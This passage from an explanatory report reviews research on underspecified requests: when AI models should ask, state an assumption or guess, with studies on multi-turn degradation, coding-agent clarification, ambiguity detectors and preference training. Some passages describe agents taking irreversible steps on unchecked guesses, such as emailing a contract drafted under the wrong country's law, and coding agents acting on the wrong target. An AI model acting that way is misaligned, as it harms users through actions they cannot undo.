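Whether a default serves most people depends on where the particular assistant's users live. The audit shows which country's rules the models assumed, but not how often they were wrong, because nobody knows where the people who ask such questions live. China's population isn't the right guide, because each assistant has different users. A company whose assistant isn't available in mainland China, for example, should expect more of its Chinese-speaking users to live elsewhere.

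The case against defaults is mostly about how they distribute the losses. The decision rule compares average losses, which can hide large differences between users. In the worked example of the Chinese letter, 90 out of 100 people want simplified characters and 10 want traditional ones. Splitting the losses between the two groups gives this:

| Response | Loss for each of the 90 | Loss for each of the 10 | Average loss |
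|---|---|---|---|
| Silent choice | 0 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Stated assumption | 0 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Clarifying question | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Covering answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On average, choosing without asking is slightly better than asking. But the whole loss then falls on ten people, who each lose more than seven times as much as they would from being asked. They are also likely to be the same people every time. Someone who writes to customers in Taipei every day will keep getting the wrong script, and those who write to Shanghai may never learn that there was a choice.

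Stating the assumption removes most of this unfairness. Each of the ten loses 0.24, not much more than the 0.20 they would lose from a question, and the other 90 lose nothing. So the objection to defaults applies mainly to silent ones, provided that people notice when a stated assumption is wrong. The loss is 0.24 if 90% of people notice, but it rises to 1.08 if only 30% do, as in the example of the factory manager.

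Users whom the default doesn't fit may well be worse than average at noticing a mistake. Wang and Suresh point out that users usually have to detect mistakes themselves, and that multilingual users who know less about local institutions are especially vulnerable. In Arabic, as Robinson and colleagues note, many people who lack access to education aren't proficient in the standard language, so the default works worst for those with the fewest other sources of information. In the decision rule, *s* should therefore be the chance that these users, rather than users in general, notice a mistake. A test with a typical group of users could easily overestimate it.

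Users don't complain about mistakes they don't notice, so a developer who relies on their feedback may think a default works better than it does.

An assistant with a memory can reduce the burden on users whom the default doesn't fit. If it remembers that someone works in Germany or writes to people in Taiwan, that user may have to correct it only once. Memory works well for facts that rarely change, such as the country someone works in, but less well for a translator with customers in both Taipei and Shanghai, or for someone who asks about their own medicine one day and their mother's the next.

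## What does a wrong assumption cost once the work goes on?

The decision rule covers a single answer, which the user reads and then accepts or corrects. When an assistant keeps working, its later steps build on the first assumption, so correcting it means redoing them. Models also recover poorly from wrong early guesses, even after the user supplies the missing detail.

### An employment contract for the wrong country

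Suppose a manager in Berlin writes to an agent in English: "Draft the standard employment contract for our new designer and get everything ready for her first day." A contract has to follow some country's law, so the agent must choose one. Wang and Suresh found that models chose US rules most often when they had to give a single answer in English, and this agent also chooses US rules.

1. It fills in an American template, which lets either side end the job at any time without notice.
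2. It writes an offer letter that summarises the contract.
3. It enters a notice period of zero in the personnel system.
4. It adds a page about leaving the company to the staff handbook.
5. It emails the contract and the letter to the designer.

After step 1, the manager can fix the problem by typing "we're in Germany", where notice normally starts at four weeks. After step 4, the agent has to find and change everything that depended on the country. If it corrects the contract but leaves the notice period at zero in the personnel system, the two records will disagree. After step 5, the designer may already have signed the contract or turned the job down.

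The mistake also gets harder to see, because the documents are well written and agree with each other. A manager who checks the letter against the contract will find nothing wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, by Almeida, Dasari and colleagues, describes the same problem in programming, where an early error can lead to wrong code, wasted computation and misleading confidence.

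### When the details arrive one at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models cope when a user reveals a task gradually. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into short pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the melting is in the last piece on the list. (The right answer is five hours, but a model that hasn't heard about the melting will get three.)

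Each of 15 models did every task ten times in each of three ways:

- with the original instruction
- with all the pieces as a list in one message
- in a conversation where a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

The conversation ended when the model got the answer right or the user had no more pieces of information to give. Models could therefore try several times, and by the end they had all of them.

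When models received the instruction gradually over a conversation, their scores were 39% lower on average than with the original instruction. When they received the reworded parts together as a list, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Splitting an instruction into two parts was enough to hurt the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a user who adds "we're in Germany" in a second message may get a worse answer.

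Models also became much less consistent. The best and worst runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average, and using the models' least random setting didn't fix this.

#### The role of early answers

In the code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation because the timing was left to the models, and some problems may both prompt early answers and be harder to solve.

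A different comparison gives better evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores. Laban and colleagues had the user repeat every detail in one last message, which raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when it got the list of details with no conversation before it. The information was the same in both cases, so what the model had already written probably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

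Even correct answers contained leftovers from old guesses. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the instructions came gradually, compared with 668 when they came all at once. An agent that turns an American contract into a German one could easily leave in clauses that don't belong there.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect everything they have told the model and give it to the model in a new conversation. Starting over can fix a draft, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

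### Do newer models still get lost?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the six tasks with newer models. They put the pieces in a more natural order, because the random order used earlier could mention a change to something before introducing it. Both studies included GPT-4o mini, and its scores were similar, so a rough comparison is fair. These are averages over the same four tasks:

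| Model | Study | Full instruction | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Laban and colleagues | 86.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Liu and colleagues | 86.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Laban and colleagues | 94.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 91.1 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Laban and colleagues | 96.0 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Liu and colleagues | 94.7 | 60.8 |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the full instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

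GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score, more than GPT-4.1 did. DeepSeek's newer model did better than its older one but still lost over a third. Models released after GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, may have improved, but there is some evidence that the underlying problem persists. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) describes frontier models that treat something mentioned earlier in a conversation as current when it no longer applies.

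Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. They attribute much of the problem to the simulated users, who never object to a wrong guess. When such a user adds another detail, the model may treat it as approval of its earlier answer. A real manager would probably say "no, that's American". But Laban and colleagues think their test was easier than real life, because real users may give up or never supply all the details.

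To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request before the first model answered. GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5 to 72.6. A memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem by themselves, because the user's messages leave out necessary information. That information is missing early in a conversation, but in these tests the model has everything it needs by the last turn. Training can help a great deal. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score in gradual conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%.

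### Agents with missing details

Software engineering is a convenient field for measuring how missing details affect agents, because automatic tests can check the finished code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared agents on 500 real software issues when they had the full description, only a summary, or a summary and the chance to question a simulated user. None of the models asked anything unless the prompt told them to. When they asked, their performance improved by up to 74% over not asking.

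Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, ran a similar test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version used a single agent that could ask questions, and another split the work between an agent that looked for missing information and one that wrote the code. In a related study, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed particular kinds of information from the issues and used Seed OSS 36B, an open model, to write the code.

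| Study | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Schuster | about 70% | 54.8% | 61.2% (one agent), 69.4% (two agents) |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | 43.8% | 23.7% | 36.8% |

The 54.8% and the roughly 70% come from a developer's summary, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026). The summary gives 70.4% as the score with full instructions, but that may be the score of an agent that had to ask before it started. Edwards and Schuster do report that the two-agent version closed the gap with fully informed agents. In the other study, the 36.8% comes from a different sample of issues and is 88% of the score with full instructions on that sample.

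So questions recovered most of what was lost to the missing details, but asking more of them didn't always help. Claude asked questions on 69% of the tasks, with roughly three per task, while a second model, Kimi K2.6, asked on 87% of them, with nearly nine per task, and ended up with the same 69.4%. *CONTRA* (2026), a later paper with a competing method, criticises the two-agent method for often missing necessary questions.

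The damage from missing details depends heavily on how easily a model can guess them. Claude still solved more than half the tasks without them, probably because an agent can learn a lot by reading the existing code. *ClarEval* (2026) is a benchmark of short programming problems with deliberately ambiguous instructions. According to the developer's summary, the success rate was 8.9% without clarification and 89.0% with it. Vague terms had the lowest success rate of any kind of ambiguity, at 6.7%. A model had little to look up, and the tests accepted only one reading, so a guess was nearly always wrong and *p* in the decision rule would be very low.

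### When a correction comes too late

An agent that asks a clarifying question may still ask it too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. "Quarter" is an underspecified category with two members, and one question at the start would have saved all that work.

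To measure the effect of timing, the researchers removed a detail from each task and then supplied it partway through, in a message that sounded like an afterthought. They timed the message by the number of actions a fully informed agent usually needed. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing detail | Never missing | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
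|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. After 70%, learning the goal did not help. Information about which data to use stayed somewhat useful for longer, perhaps because agents could find part of the answer by exploring.

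Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support their general conclusion that a clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. In code repair, a detail that arrived at the 90% point was still much better than no detail. This may be partly because a fully informed agent needed only one action for some of these tasks, so "10%" and "90%" were the same moment. The samples are also small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each row.

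The researchers explain the decline with a formula:

value of a correction at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*C*(*t*) is the share of actions so far that depend on the missing detail. In the contract example, every action depends on the country, so *C* is 1 after the first step and the formula gives a correction no value. That can't be right for a draft, which the agent can rewrite. The formula assumes that nobody can undo a step, which in the example is true only of the email.

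When agents could decide for themselves whether to ask for clarification, they rarely asked early. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### When a wrong guess is cheap

*ClarEval* includes a request to "organize" a list. CodeLlama 70B guessed that this meant sorting by ID in ascending order, and the benchmark counted that as a failure. But a person who wanted descending order would notice immediately and fix it with one more message, so the guess would do them about as little harm as a clarifying question.

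The decision rule can handle both this case and the contract with one more number. Let *r* be the burden on the user of having the work redone, including the wait and the time needed to check it again. The expected loss from a stated assumption becomes:

(1 − *p*)[*s*(*c* + *r*) + (1 − *s*)(1 + *L*)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent is 80% sure of the country, an unnoticed error does harm of 4, and nine in ten managers notice a wrong assumption. Answering a question is a burden of 0.1, and 5% of questions get no usable reply. If redoing the work is no trouble, stating an assumption loses 0.118 and asking loses 0.15, so the agent should go ahead. Asking becomes better once *r* passes 0.18, which is less than twice the burden of answering a question. For the sorted list, where everyone notices a wrong assumption and *r* is close to zero, stating an assumption with the same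 80% confidence loses only 0.02.

A wrong guess does little harm when the user can spot the error before relying on the result and can easily have it redone. These conditions matter more than the length of the job. An agent can rewrite a long report in minutes, though the user has to read it again, whereas a one-line email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back.

Software sometimes detects a wrong assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a trained model that could ask the user a question after an agent had tried to use a tool, such as a shop's order system, and seen the result. Success rates rose by an average of 3.7%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. This works best when a wrong guess produces an error message, but writing an American contract for a German employee does not produce one.

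Agents can also fill some gaps by looking for the missing details themselves. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long, underspecified tasks, classifies a gap as benign if the agent can infer what it needs, for instance by listing the files in a folder. The Berlin agent could have found the company's address on an old letter.

Laban and colleagues found that one task, translating a German document into English, didn't suffer when it was split across several messages. Each new message added two sentences, which didn't change the translation of the earlier ones. But if a user asks for a translation into Chinese and mentions Taipei only at the end, that affects every sentence. The assistant can redo a letter quickly, but a new translation won't correct 5,000 copies of a manual that have already been printed.

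Agents should be most careful before steps like that, but they don't seem to be. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of popular coding agents on 69 families of tasks in running software systems, varying how clearly the instructions identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and signs of greater potential damage only weakly affected their behaviour.

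## Can a model tell when a category needs narrowing?

An assistant has to detect an underspecified category before it can choose how to respond. Su and Cardie found that models often fail to act on ambiguity they recognise. Recognising it is also hard. Having a model ask for clarification whenever it is unsure of its answer works badly, because it can be unsure about a clear question and confident about an ambiguous one.

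### Two reasons to be unsure

"Can I drink grapefruit juice with pitavastatin?" is fully specified, so any uncertainty about the answer comes from missing knowledge. If the question says "statins" instead, a model could have the right answer for every statin and still lack the name of the one the user takes. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from an ambiguous request aleatoric. A web search can supply the facts about pitavastatin, but only the user or the context can supply the name of the drug.

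In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested whether common measures of uncertainty still work when a request is ambiguous. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and an ambiguous one that lacked a detail a person would need to answer it. They ran 16 measures on five models and checked how well each measure picked out bad replies, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For the ambiguous questions, any reply that didn't ask for clarification counted as bad.

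The best of the 16 measures scored 0.644 on single-answer questions alone. With ambiguous questions mixed in, all 16 did worse, and the best scored 0.453. The models usually settled on one reading of an ambiguous question and answered it confidently, so they seemed surer of these answers than of their ordinary mistakes.

Questions with several acceptable answers caused the opposite error. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and considers *N* animals equally good, it assigns each a probability of 1/*N*, and a measure based on probability gives an uncertainty of log *N*. An assistant that asked for clarification only when this number was high would needlessly ask which desert animal the user had in mind, but would tell a patient on pravastatin to avoid grapefruit without asking which statin they take.

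According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), combining several measures doesn't solve the problem, but adding a separate signal for ambiguity helped predict which answers would be wrong.

### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to check whether a request needs narrowing is to ask the model whether it is ambiguous. When Su and Cardie tried this, the models flagged many clear questions as ambiguous, along with many that someone had already clarified. GPT-4.1 flagged 52.2% of the questions rewritten to supply the missing detail, and GPT-4o flagged 65.4%. An assistant that did this would often ask for more detail from someone who had already said "simvastatin".

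Models may also call a question ambiguous when they lack the knowledge to answer it. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that they tend to label queries ambiguous and seldom report that they are unable to answer them.

Most studies summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen ambiguous question higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking the model directly averaged between 0.49 and 0.58, depending on the model. Those models were fairly small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.67 on AmbigQA in a separate study.

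### Measuring the spread of answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how spread out they are. The usual measure is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Entropy is 0 bits if all answers fall in one group and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.

On its own, the spread can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A method called clarification ensembling tries to do so by writing several clarified versions of the question and subtracting the average entropy that remains once the question is clear:

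ambiguity = *H*(answers to the original) − average *H*(answers to each clarified version)

Suppose the clarified versions name the five statins prescribed in the UK, all equally likely. The correct answers are "avoid it" for one, "one or two small glasses" for another and "no restriction" for the other three. Three imaginary models would get these results:

| Model | Entropy for "statins" | Average entropy once the drug is named | Measured ambiguity |
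|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer for each drug | 1.37 bits | 0 | 1.37 bits |
| Guesses in the same proportions whatever the drug | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits | 0 |
| Says "avoid it" for every drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction correctly separates the model with knowledge of the drugs from the one that guesses. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found a similar pattern in real models. Clarification reduced their uncertainty most when ambiguity had caused it and least when they lacked knowledge. But the method detects no ambiguity in the model that applies one rule to every statin, where a warning is most needed.

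*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring a request's ambiguity without using answers. The method has a model write clarified versions of the request, groups those that express the same reading, and computes the entropy over the readings. It can also weight the readings by likelihood, since someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably means the American one. The weighted version averaged an AUROC of 0.633 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. On AmbigQA, it also needed about a quarter as much text as clarification ensembling.

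Leaving out the answers can also make a category seem to need narrowing when it doesn't. "Can I take statins while I'm pregnant?" has as many readings as the grapefruit question but needs no narrowing, because the four drugs checked earlier share an answer. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that their method would still count such a question as ambiguous, but argue that the difference between readings may matter later in the conversation, as it would if the woman then asked about breastfeeding. An assistant therefore needs to use the readings to find the category's members, then compare their answers to see whether the choice between them matters now.

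#### Rewording the question

Some methods reword the question before sampling answers, on the theory that an ambiguous question will produce different answers when its wording changes. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, so its paraphrase may remove the ambiguity being measured. They use mechanical rules instead, such as replacing a word with a synonym, expanding "who's" to "who is" or adding "Hey so" to the start.

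This raised the average AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.64, but much of the gain came from questions about photographs. On AmbigQA, the scores for three models were 0.63, 0.50 and 0.52. The method also seems unlikely to help much with statins, because a model that always assumes simvastatin will probably still do so after "Hey so".

### Simulating what users would say

INTENT-SIM, which Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, introduced, measures the spread of what users might mean. It has four steps:

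1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of the groups is the score, and a higher score is a stronger reason to ask.

In one of their examples, the task is to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. The model asks what type of trunk the user means. Six simulated users mean the back of a car and four mean a large box, so the score is:

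*H* = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

If nine out of ten simulated users wanted simplified characters for a Chinese translation, the score would be 0.47 bits, whether the text was a business letter or a factory safety notice. But a mistake in the safety notice could injure someone. The simulation can supply a rough *p* for the decision rule, but it leaves out the stakes that determine the value of information. It also ignores whether the assistant's answer would depend on which kind of user is asking. If five simulated users took pravastatin and five took rosuvastatin, the score would be one bit, even though the assistant would have no reason to ask which drug the user takes because the answer would be the same for both.

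Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how well it identified requests where clarification would improve the model's output. This is harder than finding ambiguity, since clarification doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge to answer. INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of six tests, but its AUROC ranged from only 0.50, which is chance, to 0.63. When GPT-3 could ask about the 30% of questions with the highest INTENT-SIM scores, it got 49% of the improvement it would have got from asking about all of them. Measuring how much GPT-3's answers varied worked equally well in that test.

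GPT-3 and the two Llama 2 models in the study are very old. A newer model should simulate users better, but it will still simulate the users it predicts are likely. If all ten simulated users take simvastatin, the entropy is 0 and the assistant won't ask which drug the user takes.

### Reading and steering activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They may contain a signal of ambiguity that doesn't show up in its answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, looked for one with a simple classifier called AU-Probe, which takes the activations at the end of a medical question and computes a weighted sum:

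score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the activations, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The system asks for clarification if the score is above 0.5. A question about treating an itchy rash scored 0.82, and the score fell to 0.39 once the user added that the rash appeared after use of a new lotion.

AU-Probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1 across four models and three datasets, whereas asking the models directly scored between 0.44 and 0.83. Scores would probably be lower in practice. The researchers had a language model make clear questions ambiguous by removing details, blurring them or adding contradictions. The probe may have partly learned to recognise this rewriting, though it also worked on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

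Liu and colleagues also report that clarification guided by the probe raised answer accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. Every question in that test was ambiguous, so always asking would have triggered clarification at least as reliably as the probe did.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looks for the signal in small groups of neurons and then changes their activity to see whether the model behaves differently. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, use a similar intervention, called steering, to make models handle ambiguity better. They worked with three models of about 8 billion parameters that answer questions about pictures, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. AmbiSteer works like this:

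1. Collect pairs of replies to the same question, one that asks or lists the possibilities and one that picks a single man.
2. Subtract the activations for the second kind of reply from those for the first, and average the differences to get a steering vector *v*.
3. Train a classifier on activations to predict whether a new question is ambiguous.
4. While the model writes its reply, change its activations from *h* to *h* + α*v*. The number α is positive if the classifier predicts ambiguity and negative if it doesn't.

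Steering alone had little effect, but it worked well when combined with an instruction to ask or list. With both always on, the models asked or listed for 86.4% of the ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of the clear ones. Using the classifier to set the direction cut the rate for clear questions to 17.0%, but also lowered the rate for ambiguous ones to 73.6%. Overall, the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

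In the half of the tests about asking, most of the remaining mistakes happened when the classifier was wrong, so detection was still the main obstacle. In the half about listing, the models more often failed to produce a list even when the classifier was right, and some of their lists described the picture incorrectly.

Both methods need a model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't share with outsiders. A picture also shows the model all the men it has to choose between, whereas a model that gets a request about "statins" has to recall the drugs.

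### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, base their account of ambiguity on this dependence on knowledge. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both films has to choose between these answers, but one that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer.

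World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a question has, and model ambiguity is the number of those answers a particular model can give. On AmbigQA, more capable models could give more of the answers, but even the best fell well short of giving them all.

To count a model's answers, Tang and colleagues first set three conditions for a valid clarification, meaning a rewritten question that settles which reading is meant:

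- **Uniqueness:** The rewritten question has exactly one answer. "Can I drink grapefruit juice with one of the newer statins?" fails, because newer statins differ too.
- **Faithfulness:** The answer is also a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is clear, but the answer isn't the voice of the snake.
- **Answer equivalence:** Clarifications with the same answer count as one. Naming pravastatin and naming rosuvastatin are therefore the same clarification of the grapefruit question.

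If every correct answer has at least one valid clarification, these conditions match each answer with exactly one group of clarifications. Going from an answer to one of its clarifications and back should therefore return the same answer. The grouping also fits the criterion for when a category needs narrowing, since it puts members that share an answer together.

#### Running the cycle on statins

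CircleClar, the researchers' method, uses that round trip as a test. It prompts the model six times to list every plausible answer, then merges the lists. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question ten times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if it appears in at least six of the ten attempts and more often than any other.

With invented counts, the grapefruit question might go like this:

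| Answer from the lists | Clarified question | Times the answer came back | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid it | Can I drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin? | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| One or two small glasses a day at most | Can I drink grapefruit juice with atorvastatin? | 7 of 10 | Yes |
| No restriction | Can I drink grapefruit juice with pravastatin? | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Only in the morning | Can I drink grapefruit juice if I take my statin at night? | 2 of 10 | No |

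The model abstains if no answers are left, gives the answer if one is left, and asks for clarification if two or more are left. Here three are left, so the model should ask, although it now also has what it needs to write an answer covering all three. The process took 50 calls to the model, not counting those that compared answers.

The round trip is probably a weaker test for statins than for actors. A model is unlikely to return to "Sterling Holloway" by luck, but only a few answers about grapefruit juice are possible, so a lucky match is more likely. Tang and colleagues also warn that a model can repeat a factual error consistently, so such an error passes the test.

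#### How well it works

The researchers compared CircleClar with simpler ways of finding the answers a model can give. They found many errors in AmbigQA's labels, such as calling "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" ambiguous because one could ask about the first woman, so they made a cleaner set of 100 questions. The scores below are for that set and combine the share of answers found that were right with the share of right answers that were found.

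| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 50 single answers | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Ask once for a list | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| Clarification ensembling, adapted to produce a list | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 |

CircleClar had the best score in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and it helped smaller models most. For GPT-5.5, it barely improved on a single call asking for a list. Clarification ensembling did better with that model, though the researchers had tuned it separately for each model and dataset.

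CircleClar also did best in most tests of whether to answer, clarify or abstain. The alternatives included asking the model to choose and explaining the counting rule to it, but this explanation made little consistent difference. In a related test, most other detectors, including INTENT-SIM, performed close to chance at identifying whether a question was ambiguous for a particular model. That comparison favours CircleClar because the researchers used a stricter version of CircleClar's round trip to decide which answers each model knew.

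The definition of a correct decision is also lenient toward models that lack relevant information. If a model has information only about pravastatin, its one answer is "no restriction", and the scoring counts giving that answer as correct. A patient on simvastatin who followed the advice could be harmed.

### Members the model misses

A model can't ask about a category member it has no information about, and none of these methods can get that information out of the model. The missing drug will never appear in simulated users' responses or in the model's lists.

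Models also omit members of a category that they can answer questions about individually. In the test on the cleaner questions, CircleClar found on average only 68% of the answers that GPT-5.5 could give when a question specified the reading. For example, a model might answer correctly when asked whether lovastatin interacts with grapefruit juice, but omit lovastatin when asked the same question about statins.

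An assistant could avoid this problem by looking up a category's members instead of recalling them. For example, it could find the statins in a drug reference and check each one. It should search for "list of statins" as well as for the user's question, because searching for the question alone may lead to a page about only one drug.

When a user asks about notice periods, the assistant only has to know that employment law differs between countries to ask "Which country do you work in?" It can look up the law afterwards. CircleClar would miss the need for this question if the model knew only British law, because it counts only answers the model can already give. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognise but can't answer. Those readings are some of the most useful to ask about when the assistant can search the web.

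### False alarms

Most of these studies report AUROC, which doesn't show how often a detector would interrupt someone whose request was clear. The tests also tend to contain about as many ambiguous questions as clear ones. If underspecified requests are less common in real use, a larger share of the interruptions will be unnecessary.

For illustration, the last column below assumes that one request in ten needs narrowing and that the assistant asks whenever the detector flags a request. AmbiSteer's figures show how often the models asked or listed.

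| Method | Ambiguous requests flagged | Clear requests flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 78% |
| Asking GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 86% |
| Asking Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 83% |
| AmbiSteer | 73.6% | 17.0% | 68% |

GPT-4 has the lowest false-alarm rate, but only because it flags so little. AmbiSteer does best overall, but about two in three of its flags would still be mistaken.

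In Tang and colleagues' results, CircleClar produced exactly the right set of answers for 84 of 100 clear questions with GPT-5.5 and 67 with one of the smaller Qwen models. Its false-alarm rates were therefore at most 16% and 33%, and probably lower, since some of the errors would have been single wrong answers rather than false alarms.

Wrongly treating a category as ambiguous does less harm if the assistant states an assumption instead of asking a question, so it can state one on much weaker evidence of ambiguity.

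## How are models trained to ask?

Many models answer underspecified requests even when they can recognise the ambiguity, so better detection alone won't make them ask. Training may be part of the reason. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people compare several replies to the same message, then train the model to write replies like the preferred ones. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that these comparisons discourage questions because people see only the next reply.

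Suppose an annotator compares two replies to "Can I drink grapefruit juice with statins?" One is "No, you should avoid it" and the other is "Which statin do you take?" The annotator will probably prefer the first because it looks complete, while the benefit of asking would only appear in the next reply, which the annotator never sees. A model trained on thousands of such comparisons would learn to guess instead of asking.

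This explanation is plausible, and Su and Cardie suspected something similar. But Zhang and colleagues call it speculation, and they didn't measure how often annotators prefer a guess to a question. Their evidence comes from changing the comparison and seeing whether the model improves.

### Judging a reply by what happens next

One test question was "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. "Football" can mean either sport, and each model answered for only one.

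Zhang and colleagues score each possible reply by how the conversation turns out:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, one for each correct answer, reply to every question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. A reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. The researchers pair higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones and train the model to prefer the higher. A direct answer wins any tie.

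If one user means soccer and another means American football, the answer "Ronaldo" scores 0.5. Asking "Do you mean soccer or American football?" can score 1. Asking "Do you mean this year or of all time?" doesn't reveal which sport the user means, so it can score at most 0.5 and ranks below the direct answer.

The researchers trained three small models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. The F1 scores below measure how closely the answers users got matched the answers they wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

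| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with replies ranked by outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

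The single-reply rankings came from an existing model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Training on these rankings helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. Training on rankings by outcome did 4 to 6 points better. So single-reply preferences seem a poor guide to which question is useful, though this doesn't prove that they make models ask too little.

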